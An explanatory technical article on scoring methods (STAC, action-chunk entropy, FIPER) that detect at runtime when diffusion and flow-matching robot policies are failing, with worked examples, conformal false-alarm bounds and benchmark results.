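# Action-consistency and sampling-disagreement scores for detecting failures of diffusion and flow-matching robot policies

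## Action chunks, repeated sampling and two kinds of disagreement

A monitoring program computes action-consistency and sampling-disagreement scores from the predictions of a robot's learned controller while the robot works. A high score indicates that the robot may fail at its task. The controllers are generative policies, which are neural networks that take in camera images and the robot's current position and randomly sample a short sequence of future actions from a learned probability distribution. They usually do this by diffusion or flow matching. The monitor can sample several sequences and measure how much they differ. It can also check whether the newest prediction agrees with the previous one, because each sequence extends into the future.

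Generative policies mostly learn by imitation. A person guides the robot through a task repeatedly, and training fits the network to the recordings. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on 15 to 200 demonstrations per task in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. With so little data, a robot soon meets situations unlike any in the recordings, which researchers call out of distribution (OOD). Errors also compound, because a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists both problems among the main obstacles to using such robots in everyday human spaces.

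An unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure. When Agia and colleagues resized the box in a box-closing task beyond the range of the demonstrations, the policy still closed it in 41% of episodes. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar box size would have raised a false alarm in each of those episodes, which is a good reason to monitor the policy's actions as well as its observations. Recordings of failures would help, but they are hard to obtain. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that producing them can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that the range of possible failures is too wide to label in advance. Both groups therefore tune their monitors on successful episodes alone.

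### From noise to an action chunk

The practice of predicting several actions at once spread in 2023. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT, a policy for a pair of low-cost robot arms that predicts the next H target positions together, as a sequence called an action chunk. Chunking reduces the number of separate predictions per task, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Zhao and colleagues ran the network at every time step, so that several chunks covered each moment, and executed a weighted average of the overlapping predictions, a method they called temporal ensembling. Averaging smooths the motion but discards the disagreement between predictions that later monitors measure. ACT also has no sampling randomness to measure. Its network takes a random input during training, but Zhao and colleagues fix that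 input at zero when the robot runs, so one observation always yields the same chunk.

Diffusion Policy, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, introduced in the same year, keeps the chunk and makes the prediction random. The program starts from an array of pure Gaussian noise with the shape of a chunk. For a two-armed robot with 14 numbers per time step and H = 16, that is 224 random numbers. A network ε, which has learned to estimate how much noise someone has mixed into a demonstrated action sequence, then cleans the array step by step. One step reads

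x ← α · (x − γ · ε(x, O, j) + σ · z)

where x is the current noisy chunk, O the observation, j the number of the step and z a fresh array of Gaussian noise. The constants α, γ and σ follow a schedule that the designer fixes beforehand. Chi and colleagues ran 100 such steps in simulation. On real robots they cut the number to 16 or fewer with a faster sampler called DDIM.

Two action chunks sampled for the same observation differ for two reasons. They start from different noise, which largely determines which region of the action space each chunk ends up in. They also receive different fresh noise z during denoising, which can still move a partly denoised chunk from one region to another.

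Flow matching also turns noise into an action chunk, but with a simpler update. Its network v learns a velocity, the direction that moves a noisy array toward a plausible chunk. In the common form, training picks a point on the straight line between a noise array and a demonstrated chunk, and fits v at that point to the direction from noise to chunk. To generate a chunk, the program follows the velocity in n small steps, x ← x + v(x, O, s)/n, while s runs from 0 to 1. These steps add no fresh noise, so two draws differ only because they started from different noise. The same is true of DDIM in its usual setting.

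To sample B action chunks, a monitor generates B noise arrays and denoises them in parallel on a GPU. Agia and colleagues used B = 32 or B = 256, depending on the task. The robot executes only one of the sampled chunks.

### Predict sixteen steps, execute eight

Robots usually use receding-horizon control, in which the policy predicts H steps, the robot executes the first k, and the policy then predicts the next H from a new observation. This is a compromise between executing the whole chunk without looking, which would make the robot slow to react to anything unexpected, and predicting again at every step, which could make it stray from its own plan. Chi and colleagues found k = 8 best for most of the tasks they tried, generally with H = 16.

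With H = 16 and k = 8, the policy predicts actions for steps 0 to 15 and the robot executes steps 0 to 7. At step 8 the policy takes a new observation and predicts steps 8 to 23. Steps 8 to 15 now have both an old and a new prediction. The length of this overlap is H − k, here eight steps. With k = 4, which Agia and colleagues used in three of their four tasks, it grows to twelve. The robot never executes the old prediction for the overlap, but it is already available to a monitor as the policy's earlier forecast of its own actions.

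A monitor can therefore score two different things.

Sampling spread is how much B chunks drawn for the same observation differ from each other. Computing it requires repeated draws at a single timestep but no memory of earlier timesteps.

Temporal consistency measures how well a policy's new prediction agrees with its previous one on the time steps both cover. Computing it requires the previous chunk, or batch of chunks, and at least one new sample. Agia and colleagues hypothesize that to predict actions eight steps ahead, a policy must in effect anticipate what the scene will look like by then. If the scene develops as anticipated, the new predictions should resemble the old ones. If the robot is in unfamiliar territory, the policy is more likely to anticipate wrongly, and the predictions should diverge. The value of this hypothesis depends on how often failures follow this pattern.

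Either quantity can be high while the other is low. A policy's samples may be tightly clustered at every moment but around a different action each time, or they may be widely spread but follow the same distribution each time.

### Why several good actions confuse both readings

People rarely demonstrate a task in only one way. In Push-T, a standard test in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the pusher can go round the block on the left or on the right. Chi and colleagues showed that a diffusion policy learns both routes, uses them about equally often, and keeps to one within an episode. Having several distinct good actions for one observation is called multimodality. Generative policies are appealing in large part because they can represent it. A network that outputs a single best guess tends to average the demonstrations, and averaging the left and right routes sends the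 pusher into the block.

A wide spread among sampled actions is hard for a monitor to interpret. It may reflect epistemic uncertainty, where the policy lacks the knowledge to choose a good action, or aleatoric uncertainty, where more than one action is reasonable. Römer and colleagues argue that variance is therefore a poor measure of a policy's uncertainty. They add that the alternatives in robot tasks are usually discrete (pick up object A, B or C; grasp from the side or from above), so when the policy is on course to succeed, each sample should fall clearly into one of the groups. Their score, action-chunk entropy, builds on that observation.

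Temporal-consistency checks can also give false alarms. If a policy is equally likely to go left or right, and the monitor compares one old sample with one new, independent sample, the two will conflict half the time even when nothing is wrong. STAC, a score from Agia and colleagues, avoids these chance conflicts by comparing whole batches of samples, but the distribution itself can change sharply when the robot chooses a side, as it should. Before the robot moves, half the samples go left and half go right. Eight steps later it is already on the right, and all the samples go right. Römer and colleagues report that STAC typically gives high uncertainty at such moments.

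A toy example makes these situations easier to compare. A robot drives towards an obstacle, and its policy outputs one steering value, where −1 takes it past on the left, +1 takes it past on the right, and values near 0 take it into the obstacle. The monitor draws B samples at one prediction and B more at the next. There are five cases to consider.

| Case | Samples at one prediction | Samples at the next | Situation |
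|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | all at +1 | all at +1 | both sides free |
| (b) | half at −1, half at +1 | half at −1, half at +1 | both sides free |
| (c) | spread evenly from −1 to +1 | spread evenly from −1 to +1 | both sides free |
| (d) | all at −1 | all at +1 | both sides free |
| (e) | all at +1 | all at +1 | right side blocked |

An ideal monitor would raise no alarm in (a) and (b). It should raise one in (c), where many of the samples hit the obstacle. Case (d) is less clear, because one change of plan far from the obstacle does no harm, while repeated changes close to it end in a crash. In (e) the robot is certainly about to fail, but the samples are identical to those in (a), so any score computed from the samples alone must give both cases the same value. To separate them, a monitor needs other information, such as the observation or the progress of the task.

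### Erratic and confident failures

Agia and colleagues divide failures this way. In an erratic failure, the predictions jitter, conflict or keep changing. Their example is a simulated task in which two mobile robot arms have 24 seconds to fold down the three lids of a box. When the box has an unfamiliar size, the arms tend to fail erratically, for example by colliding with the box or its lids. Cases (c) and (d) are the toy versions.

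In a confident failure, the policy's predictions are concentrated and consistent, but the task still goes wrong. "Confident" here describes only the shape of the samples, not how well the policy understands the situation. For example, two arms carry a cloth towards an object that they should cover. When the object is in an unfamiliar position, the policy tends to let go of the cloth before reaching it, smoothly and without hesitation. This is case (e). Agia and colleagues call it a task progression failure and use a separate detector for it, a vision-language model that takes the video as input. How badly disagreement scores do on such episodes is an empirical question.

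The division is rough. It sorts episodes by the policy's outputs, and one task can produce both kinds of failure. Agia and colleagues note that the box-closing policy sometimes fails consistently too, and that their two categories may not cover every failure.

### From a score to an alarm

The threshold for a score usually comes from calibration rollouts, which are recorded episodes in which the policy succeeded. The monitor replays each of the M rollouts and records the highest score reached at any step. It raises an alarm during an episode exactly when the episode's highest score passes the threshold, so one number per episode is enough. The later guarantee relies on this maximum because scores within an episode depend on one another, so treating each step as a separate test would be unsound.

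Next, someone chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate δ, sorts the M highest scores from low to high, and takes as threshold the value of rank

⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call this the conformal quantile. For M = 50 and δ = 0.05 the product is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the second-highest value of the fifty.

The formula works because, if a new successful episode comes from the same distribution as the other fifty, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 51 episodes' highest scores (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%, below the 5% allowed. This reasoning requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the monitor.

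The guarantee requires enough calibration rollouts. With M = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula sets the threshold at the eleventh of ten values, so no finite threshold carries the guarantee. The smallest M that works at this δ is 19. With ten rollouts, the best available threshold is the highest of the ten values, which bounds the false alarm rate at 1/11, about 9%. This limit affects published results because real robots are slow and ten rollouts is a common number. Agia and colleagues calibrated their one real-world task on ten rollouts at the 95th percentile, so the 5% bound does not extend to that experiment.

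The guarantee also has a narrow scope. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, so any particular set of fifty may give a stricter or laxer result. It covers only new successes that resemble the calibration episodes, not successes in unfamiliar situations. Agia and colleagues manually removed episodes in which the policy succeeded in an unacceptable way, for example with jitter, because keeping them would have made the monitor treat jitter as normal. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover jittery successes in later use. To save effort, they also tried calibrating on the human demonstrations, but false alarms rose significantly because a policy drifts into states that the demonstrator never visited.

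The guarantee does not cover how many failures a monitor catches. A monitor that gave each episode a random score would satisfy the same bound, but it would flag failures only as often as it raised false alarms. Showing that a score detects failures requires testing it on failed episodes.

Those tests use the same terms. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm at any step. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful episodes in which it raises none. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. It is more informative than accuracy when successes and failures are unequal in number. For example, on 95 successes and 5 failures, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 95% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

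Detection time is the first step at which the monitor raises an alarm in a failed episode. Römer and colleagues express it as a fraction of the maximum episode length. It covers only the failures that the monitor caught, so it means little without the other metrics. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every episode has a perfect detection time but a TNR of zero. Accuracy can also mislead without detection time, because a monitor that raises alarms only at the time limit, when the task is clearly unfinished, can have excellent accuracy but leave no time for anyone to intervene.

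## STAC: comparing the action distributions of successive predictions

Statistical temporal action consistency (STAC) compares old and new predictions and produces one score that grows over an episode. Agia and colleagues introduced it as the faster of two detectors in a monitor called Sentinel. The slower detector is the vision-language model that checks the robot's progress on video. Sentinel raises an alarm as soon as either detector does.

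### One running total per episode

The program goes through the same steps at every prediction:

1. It samples B action chunks for the current observation. The robot executes the first k actions of one of them.
2. It keeps only the last H − k steps of each chunk in the previous batch, and only the first H − k steps of each chunk in the new batch. Both sets of segments now cover the same moments in time.
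3. It estimates a distance D between the two sets.
4. It adds D to a running total η, which starts at zero.
5. It raises an alarm if η exceeds the threshold γ.

After j comparisons the total is

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

Each batch is compared first with the one before it and then with the one after it, so the monitor needs only one batch per prediction. In Agia and colleagues' Close Box task, an episode lasts up to 120 time steps (24 seconds) and the policy predicts every four steps, which allows up to 30 predictions and 29 comparisons.

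Agia and colleagues give two reasons for adding up the distances instead of testing each one separately. A jittery policy may produce distances that are slightly too large throughout the episode, so that no single one stands out. Another policy may change its plan more often than it does in successful episodes, but no more sharply. The sum detects both patterns, though it also grows with the length of the episode.

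### Estimating a distance from samples

The monitor can't compare the policy's two probability distributions directly, because a diffusion policy generates chunks without computing how probable they are. Finding the probability of one segment would require averaging over every series of noisy intermediate chunks that could lead to it, and over every action the policy might have predicted outside the overlap. Agia and colleagues therefore estimate the distance between the distributions from the samples, and they tried three ways of doing so.

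Let a₁ … a_B be the old segments and b₁ … b_B the new ones. All three estimates use a similarity function, called a kernel:

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

The kernel equals 1 when two segments are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth β determines how far apart two segments must be to count as different.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set to the average similarity between the sets:

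D = mean κ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + mean κ(bᵢ, bⱼ) − 2 · mean κ(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Strictly speaking, this is the squared MMD. If both sets come from the same distribution, a segment resembles the other set as much as its own, and the terms cancel. That holds for any number of modes (separate clusters of likely actions), so having two modes does not by itself raise the score.

The other two estimates use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable the samples from one distribution are under that distribution than under another. This requires densities. The program obtains them by kernel density estimation: it places a Gaussian bump on every sample and averages the bumps. With p_old and p_new for the two resulting densities,

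forward KL: D = mean over bᵢ of log [p_new(bᵢ) / p_old(bᵢ)]

reverse KL: D = mean over aᵢ of log [p_old(aᵢ) / p_new(aᵢ)]

Forward KL is large when the policy now predicts actions that were improbable in its previous prediction, while reverse KL is large when the policy no longer predicts actions that it predicted before.

The settings differ between Push-T, Close Box and Push Chair, a task in which a real robot tucks a chair under a table. But H is 16 in all three.

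| Setting | Push-T | Close Box | Push Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples B | 256 | 32 | 256 |
| Steps executed k | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Overlap H − k | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Numbers in one segment | 16 | 144 | 72 |
| Bandwidth for MMD | median heuristic | 1 / number of action dimensions | median heuristic |
| Bandwidth for KL | √λ | 1 | √λ |

The median heuristic sets the bandwidth from the typical distance between samples. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the overlapping actions, which is their variance in the direction where they vary most. Both settings adapt to how widely the samples scatter. Agia and colleagues report that automatic settings like these, or defaults, were good enough. The KL scores are not accurate estimates of the divergence, because 256 samples are too few to map out a density in 72 dimensions, but an alarm only needs a score that is reliably higher in failed episodes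 than in successful ones.

The segments contain the velocities of the robot's hands but not the binary commands that open and close the grippers. Agia and colleagues found that leaving out discrete or noisy components can improve the score. However, if a policy's successive predictions differ only in when to release an object, that disagreement does not directly increase the total.

### The steering example, scored

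The values below illustrate how these distances behave for the toy robot that drives towards an obstacle. They are calculated for this example, not taken from Agia and colleagues. They assume very large batches and a bandwidth of 1, so the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²).

| Old samples | New samples | Squared MMD | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at +1 | all at +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half at −1, half at +1 | half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
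| spread evenly from −1 to +1 | spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half at −1, half at +1 | all at +1 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| all at −1 | all at +1 | 1.96 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When the policy commits to one side, the old samples are split evenly between the two sides and the new samples are all on one. Two samples on opposite sides are 2 apart and have a similarity of exp(−4), or 0.018. The old samples therefore have an average similarity of 0.509, both to each other and to the new samples. The new samples have a similarity of 1 to each other, so the MMD is 0.509 + 1 − 2 · 0.509 = 0.49.

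Keeping two options open gives a score of zero, as intended. The even spread also scores zero, although many of its samples steer into the obstacle. STAC measures change between predictions, so a policy whose samples are equally scattered at every prediction looks consistent. A monitor needs some measure of sampling spread to catch that case.

Under MMD, committing to one side adds a quarter as much to the score as a full reversal. If the robot commits once in every episode, the calibration rollouts include that commitment too, so the threshold already accounts for it. Failures are harder to detect in tasks where the number of choices varies. A successful episode with four commitments has the same total as an episode with one full reversal, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the first will also fail to flag the second.

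Forward KL scores commitment about a sixth as high as a reversal, because the new actions were among the old ones. Reverse KL scores it a third as high, because half of the old actions have disappeared.

Finite batches add noise to the MMD estimate. If the averages within each batch include each sample's comparison with itself, two batches of B samples from the same two-mode distribution have an expected squared MMD of about 0.98/B, which is 0.03 for B = 32 and 0.004 for B = 256. For tightly clustered samples, the noise nearly disappears at any batch size. This is consistent with Agia and colleagues needing the larger batches for Push-T and Push Chair, where the policy has more distinct options, but only 32 samples for Close Box.

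### Does familiarity make the next observation predictable?

The argument for STAC depends on the self-prediction hypothesis, which is that a policy in familiar conditions in effect predicts the state it will reach k steps later. This hypothesis combines several separate assumptions, each of which can fail.

STAC assumes, first, that familiar situations are predictable. If a policy has learned its task perfectly, its old prediction for the overlap averages over everything that could happen in the next k steps, with the right actions for each possibility. By the time of the new prediction, one of those possibilities has happened, so the two distributions match only if every possibility requires the same actions. Otherwise even a perfect policy gets a positive distance. For exact forward KL, the average distance equals the mutual information between the next observation and the overlapping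 actions, given the current observation, which measures how much the new observation reveals about what to do next. When it reveals which of two equally likely sides the robot has taken, this quantity is log 2, or 0.69. The table shows 0.67 because the kernel blurs the two modes slightly.

Some of this surprise comes from the robot's random choice of which chunk to execute. STAC compares the new batch with the continuations of every chunk in the old batch, not just the one the robot executed. This fits the high scores that Römer and colleagues saw when the robot committed to one course of action. They ran the MMD version using some of the released code, mostly on tasks where the number of good actions depends on the observation.

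Randomness in the surroundings has a similar effect. Agia and colleagues suggest a smaller k for highly dynamic or unpredictable environments, so that less can happen between two predictions. They also suggest comparing fewer steps if the actions near the end of the chunks vary a lot.

The hypothesis also assumes that predictions disagree in unfamiliar situations, but a policy whose output hardly depends on the observation will make consistent predictions anywhere, even while the robot stalls or drifts off. In tests dominated by such failures, STAC caught only 44% of them.

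Disagreement also doesn't always lead to failure, since a robot that loses its grip on an object has good reason to change its plan and reach for it again. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which describes a later monitor that also compares overlapping predictions, points out that replanning occurs naturally in successful episodes and that only persistent replanning indicates likely failure. STAC's total partly reflects this because it grows with each change of plan. But the total never falls after a successful recovery, so an early slip leaves less room for later harmless changes before STAC raises an alarm.

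These objections don't refute the hypothesis, which concerns a correlation. They suggest that we should expect the correlation in tasks with a predictable course and for policies that respond to unfamiliar input by changing their output. Experiments are needed to determine whether enough failures are of this kind.

### Push-T: several routes to the goal

Push-T is in one respect the hardest of the three tasks for a consistency score, because it offers a choice of routes. Agia and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations, then varied the size and proportions of the T-shaped block beyond the range in the demonstrations. An episode counted as a success if the block covered more than 90% of the target within 300 steps. The policy typically failed by leaving the block on the target in the wrong orientation.

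STAC was compared with the best score from each of several other families. Every score was summed over the episode, with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of 50 calibration rollouts, so the methods differed only in what they summed. Only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%. Sampling spread did poorly because the samples can scatter widely in both successful and failed episodes.

A score based on the observation alone also did well. A neural network reduces each observation to a short vector called an embedding, and the score measures how far the current embedding lies from those of the calibration rollouts. In Push-T, unfamiliar blocks happened to coincide with failure, so a detector of unfamiliar blocks also detected failures.

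Another comparison tested whether STAC needs whole distributions. The simpler alternative takes the overlap segment of the chunk that the robot actually executed and measures its distance to the closest of the B new segments:

D = min over i of ‖a_executed − bᵢ‖

In the steering example, this score looks better than MMD because a robot that goes right and keeps going right scores zero. On Push-T, it did worse than the other baselines. Agia and colleagues attribute this to false alarms caused by random sampling, since the new batch may contain no close match for a particular old chunk even when nothing is wrong. Adding a comparison over time to the other baselines improved them marginally at best. Good results required both the comparison over time and a distance between distributions. The choice of distance mattered much less, as MMD and the KL versions performed about equally well.

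The experiments with k are the closest thing to a test of the self-prediction hypothesis. STAC detected 95% of failures with k = 8, 78% with k = 4 and only 61% with k = 2, while the TNR stayed above 95%. A smaller k lengthens the overlap between successive predictions, so the drop cannot be due to having too few actions to compare. Agia and colleagues explain that little changes in the scene within two steps, so the two predictions are similar whether or not the policy is failing. The score therefore needs enough time for the scene to depart from what the policy predicted. This is in tension with the advice to choose a small k in unpredictable environments, and it makes the monitor's sensitivity depend on a setting that engineers normally choose for control.

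### Close Box: unfamiliar boxes that the policy can still close

Close Box tests whether a monitor can distinguish failures from successes in unfamiliar situations. Agia and colleagues used 50 demonstrations from a script that moved the two arms through a series of waypoints, so the policy had fewer distinct options than in Push-T. The policy succeeded in 91% of episodes with familiar box sizes and 41% with unfamiliar ones. The results below are for unfamiliar sizes, averaged over three random seeds.

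| Score | TPR | TNR | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 0.99 | 0.93 | 14.7 s |
| STAC with forward KL | 0.99 | 0.85 | 14.0 s |
| STAC with reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.97 | 15.1 s |
| Distance to the closest new sample | 1.00 | 0.27 | 12.4 s |
| Variance of the samples | 0.28 | 1.00 | 17.3 s |
| Embedding from the policy's own encoder | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.6 s |
| Embedding from CLIP, a pretrained image network | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.2 s |
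| Embedding from ResNet, a pretrained image network | 1.00 | 0.00 | 15.5 s |

All three embedding scores flagged every episode with an unfamiliar box, including every success. The score from the policy's own encoder took less than two seconds on average to do so. STAC with MMD flagged nearly all the failures but only 7% of the successes. This difference is the best evidence that monitoring the policy's output provides information that monitoring its input doesn't.

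The evidence that STAC is the best way to monitor the policy's output is weaker. A score based on the policy's denoising loss matched it on unfamiliar boxes, with a TPR of 1.00 and a TNR of 0.94. Over familiar and unfamiliar boxes together, STAC with MMD had an accuracy of 96%, compared with 94% for the denoising loss. STAC's advantage is that it performed well on both tasks, while the denoising loss did worse than STAC on Push-T.

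On Close Box, forward KL had a false-alarm rate of 15%, against 3% for reverse KL, even though forward KL is more lenient towards commitment in the steering example. Scripted demonstrations leave few real choices to commit to, so the false alarms must come from something else, such as new samples that land where the old density is very low. The logarithm in forward KL gives large values for such samples.

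STAC took 14.7 seconds on average to detect the failures with unfamiliar boxes, about 61% of the time limit. With familiar sizes it took 7.2 seconds and detected all the failures, with a TNR of 0.94. We cannot tell from these times whether an alarm would have prevented damage, because Agia and colleagues labelled an episode as failed if the task was unfinished at the time limit and did not mark when it went wrong. They also ran the monitors on recordings, so no alarm stopped a robot. In his dissertation, Agia acknowledges the limitation that the method aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

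In a separate comparison on Close Box, the prediction length H made little difference. Accuracy was 93% at H = 8, 93% at H = 12 and 98% at H = 16. Since k was 4 throughout, predictions at H = 8 overlapped by only four steps, which was still enough for a useful score. Agia and colleagues suggest that calibration may even out the effect of H, because the threshold comes from rollouts with the same H.

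### Push Chair: twenty episodes on a real robot

In the real-world test, a single arm on a mobile base had to push a chair under a round table. Agia and colleagues extracted the training data from 15 videos of a person doing the task, using software that tracked the hand and the chair. For the test, they varied the chair's starting position beyond the range in the videos. Most failures occurred because the chair rotated to one side during the push.

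The test set contained ten successes and ten failures. STAC, computed here with reverse KL, detected eight of the failures and raised one false alarm, for a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90. The variance of the samples detected six failures, also with one false alarm. The distance to the closest new sample detected seven, with two false alarms.

These results agree with the simulations, but the methods differ by only one or two episodes. The exact 95% confidence interval for eight detections in ten runs is about 44% to 97%, which includes the rates of both competing methods. The figures are also sensitive to H. STAC caught all ten failures with H = 8 and eight with H = 12, with two false alarms in each case. The experiment shows that the score can work on a real robot with noisy sensors, but it is too small to rank the methods.

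### What the bound on false alarms requires

Agia and colleagues state STAC's conformal guarantee in their Proposition 1. For a new successful rollout from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts, the probability that η ever exceeds γ is at most δ.

The proof in their appendix applies the usual ranking argument to the final totals and adds one step specific to STAC. Every distance is zero or more, so the running total never decreases, and if it passes γ at any point, it is still above γ at the end.

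The main text sets γ to the plain 1 − δ quantile of the calibration totals, while the appendix uses the conformal quantile, which the proof requires. For M = 50 and δ = 0.05, the plain quantile is the 48th smallest total and the conformal quantile is the 49th. A new success exceeds the 48th with a probability of up to 3/51, or 5.9%, so the proposition's 5% limit holds with the appendix's threshold but not quite with the main text's.

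The measured false-alarm rates on familiar boxes were 5% for reverse KL, 6% for MMD and 10% for forward KL. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not satisfy the bound exactly, because it holds only on average over calibration sets and they could run only a few random seeds. Even with the stricter threshold, about one in thirty calibration sets of size 50 will produce a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

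The step about the running total also has a small gap. A true KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate from samples can be. For example, if half the old samples are at −0.5 and half at +0.5, all the new ones are at 0, and the bandwidth is 1, the reverse KL estimate is −0.13, because the estimated new density is higher at the old samples than the estimated old density. A total with negative terms can rise above γ and fall back before the end of the episode, which the proof rules out. Squared MMD does not have this problem as long as the averages include each sample's comparison with itself. For KL, calibrating on the highest total that each rollout reaches, instead of its final total, closes the gap. Negative values are probably rare in practice, since every sample raises the estimated density at its own position, but the proof as written doesn't cover the KL versions.

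Push Chair used reverse KL, so this gap applies there, and its ten calibration rollouts are too few for a 5% bound. The threshold's actual bound depends on how the program computed the 95th percentile of the ten totals. If it took the highest total, the bound is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Many statistics programs instead interpolate between the two highest totals, which gives a bound between 9.1% and 18.2%.

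The observed false alarm in one of ten successes is in line with these figures. But with only ten rollouts to set the threshold, the true false-alarm rate has roughly a one-in-nine chance of exceeding 20%, even if the threshold is the highest of their scores. The bound also covers only successes with the chair in a familiar position.

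## Action-chunk entropy in FIPER: measuring how scattered the samples are

STAC misses a policy whose samples scatter equally widely at every prediction, so a monitor also needs to measure the spread itself. Variance, the mean squared distance of the samples from their average, can be high even when every sample is a good action, because good alternatives often lie far apart.

Entropy avoids part of this problem. The monitor divides the range of actions into cells, counts the share p of the samples in each cell, and computes

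E = −Σ p · log p

The entropy is zero if all the samples land in one cell and highest if they fill every cell evenly. The values below are calculated for the steering example, assuming ten cells between −1 and +1, and are not published results.

| Samples | Variance | Entropy (natural log) | Entropy in bits (log base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half at −1, half at +1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
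| spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0.33 | 2.30 | 3.32 |

Variance is three times as high when the samples split cleanly between two options as when they scatter evenly, although the scatter is the worrying case. Entropy is higher for the scatter because it depends on how many cells the samples occupy and how evenly they fill them, not on how far apart the cells are.

Multimodality still raises entropy, though. Six equally likely and perfectly sharp options have an entropy of 2.58 bits, not far below that of the even scatter. Entropy also doesn't depend on whether the options are safe. If half the samples go to +1, which is safe, and half to 0, which hits the obstacle, the entropy is the same as for an even split between two safe sides.

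Agia and colleagues included variance among their baselines, and it missed many failures. On Close Box, with familiar and unfamiliar boxes combined, it had a TPR of 0.26 and a TNR of 0.96. On Push Chair its TPR was 0.60. Multimodality probably doesn't explain the Close Box result, because the scripted demonstrations left the policy few real choices. STAC caught 99% of the same Close Box failures. The predictions were evidently changing from one moment to the next, while the samples at any one moment were seldom more scattered than in successful episodes. The entropy score described next might well miss these failures too, since a tight cluster occupies few cells wherever it lies, but Römer and colleagues did not test it on Close Box.

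### From a batch of chunks to one number

Action-chunk entropy (ACE) applies this idea to whole action chunks. At every prediction, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It samples B action chunks and converts them into B predicted paths of the robot's hand.
2. For one future time step, it takes the B predicted hand positions and divides the space they span into cells. The width of a cell in each dimension is a fixed fraction α of the range that the actions covered in the calibration rollouts.
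3. It counts the share of samples in each cell and computes the entropy in bits.
4. It repeats this for all H time steps in the chunk and adds up the results.
5. It adds the scores of the most recent w predictions and compares the sum to a threshold.

Römer and colleagues treat the time steps separately because a histogram over whole chunks would need far too many samples. With ten cells per dimension, three dimensions and H = 8, it would have 10²⁴ cells. Positions at a single time step lie closer together, and a histogram of them needs at most a thousand cells. They also tried other entropy estimators, but found binning faster, more robust and easier to tune.

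The shortcut discards information about how the actions within a chunk relate from one step to the next. Suppose half the chunks stay on the left throughout and half stay on the right. ACE would be the same if every chunk switched sides at every step, with half of them on each side at any given time, even though that policy would be jittering.

The number of samples also limits the score. A batch of 32 has an entropy of at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits per time step, which it reaches when every sample is in its own cell. Spreading the samples further apart doesn't raise ACE.

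Hand positions have fewer dimensions than the policy's raw outputs, and disagreement about them is easier to interpret. It may reflect doubt about where to grasp an object, for example, whereas a large spread in joint velocities may have no such meaning. If a policy outputs joint angles or velocities, the monitor can still calculate hand positions using the arm's geometry. Adding the hand's orientation did not improve the results. However, because the score uses only hand positions, uncertainty about when to close the gripper does not directly raise it.

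### Requiring a second warning from the observations

Successful episodes can also contain moments of high entropy, for instance because demonstrators did the task in different ways. Römer and colleagues therefore combine ACE with a second score in a monitor called FIPER, short for Failure Prediction at Runtime. The second score measures how novel an observation is. It is the error of a network trained on successful episodes to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, each summed over its own window, exceed their thresholds at the same time.

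This logical AND is meant to filter out two kinds of false alarm. An unfamiliar box doesn't set off an alarm if all the samples agree, because ACE stays low, and disagreement in a familiar scene doesn't set one off because the novelty score stays low. As a result, FIPER can catch only failures that raise both scores. In the steering example with the right side blocked, all the samples go to +1 and the entropy is zero, so FIPER gives no alarm however strange the scene looks. Sentinel combines its detectors with a logical OR instead, because each is supposed to catch failures that the other misses.

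### Five tasks and an uneven lead

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. In Sorting, a simulated arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. In Stacking, it has to place any one of three blocks on a target area. Both use flow-matching policies. Push-T and Push Chair reuse the recordings from Agia and colleagues. In Pretzel, a real arm folds a rope into a pretzel shape. In some Pretzel episodes, the researchers gave the rope a twist about its own axis that can't be seen in the first camera image but made the rope spring back after the robot had laid it down.

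Each simulated task had 50 calibration rollouts and 300 to 800 test episodes. The two real tasks had only 10 calibration rollouts and 20 test episodes. The table gives balanced accuracy, with TPR and TNR in brackets.

| Task | STAC | ACE alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.48 (0.09 / 0.86) | 0.65 (0.76 / 0.54) | 0.66 (0.75 / 0.57) |
| Stacking | 0.66 (0.35 / 0.96) | 0.73 (0.84 / 0.61) | 0.73 (0.84 / 0.62) |
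| Push-T | 0.71 (0.49 / 0.93) | 0.71 (0.99 / 0.43) | 0.71 (0.98 / 0.44) |
| Pretzel | 0.67 (0.69 / 0.64) | 0.82 (1.00 / 0.64) | 0.85 (1.00 / 0.70) |
| Push Chair | 0.88 (1.00 / 0.75) | 0.80 (1.00 / 0.60) | 0.96 (1.00 / 0.93) |
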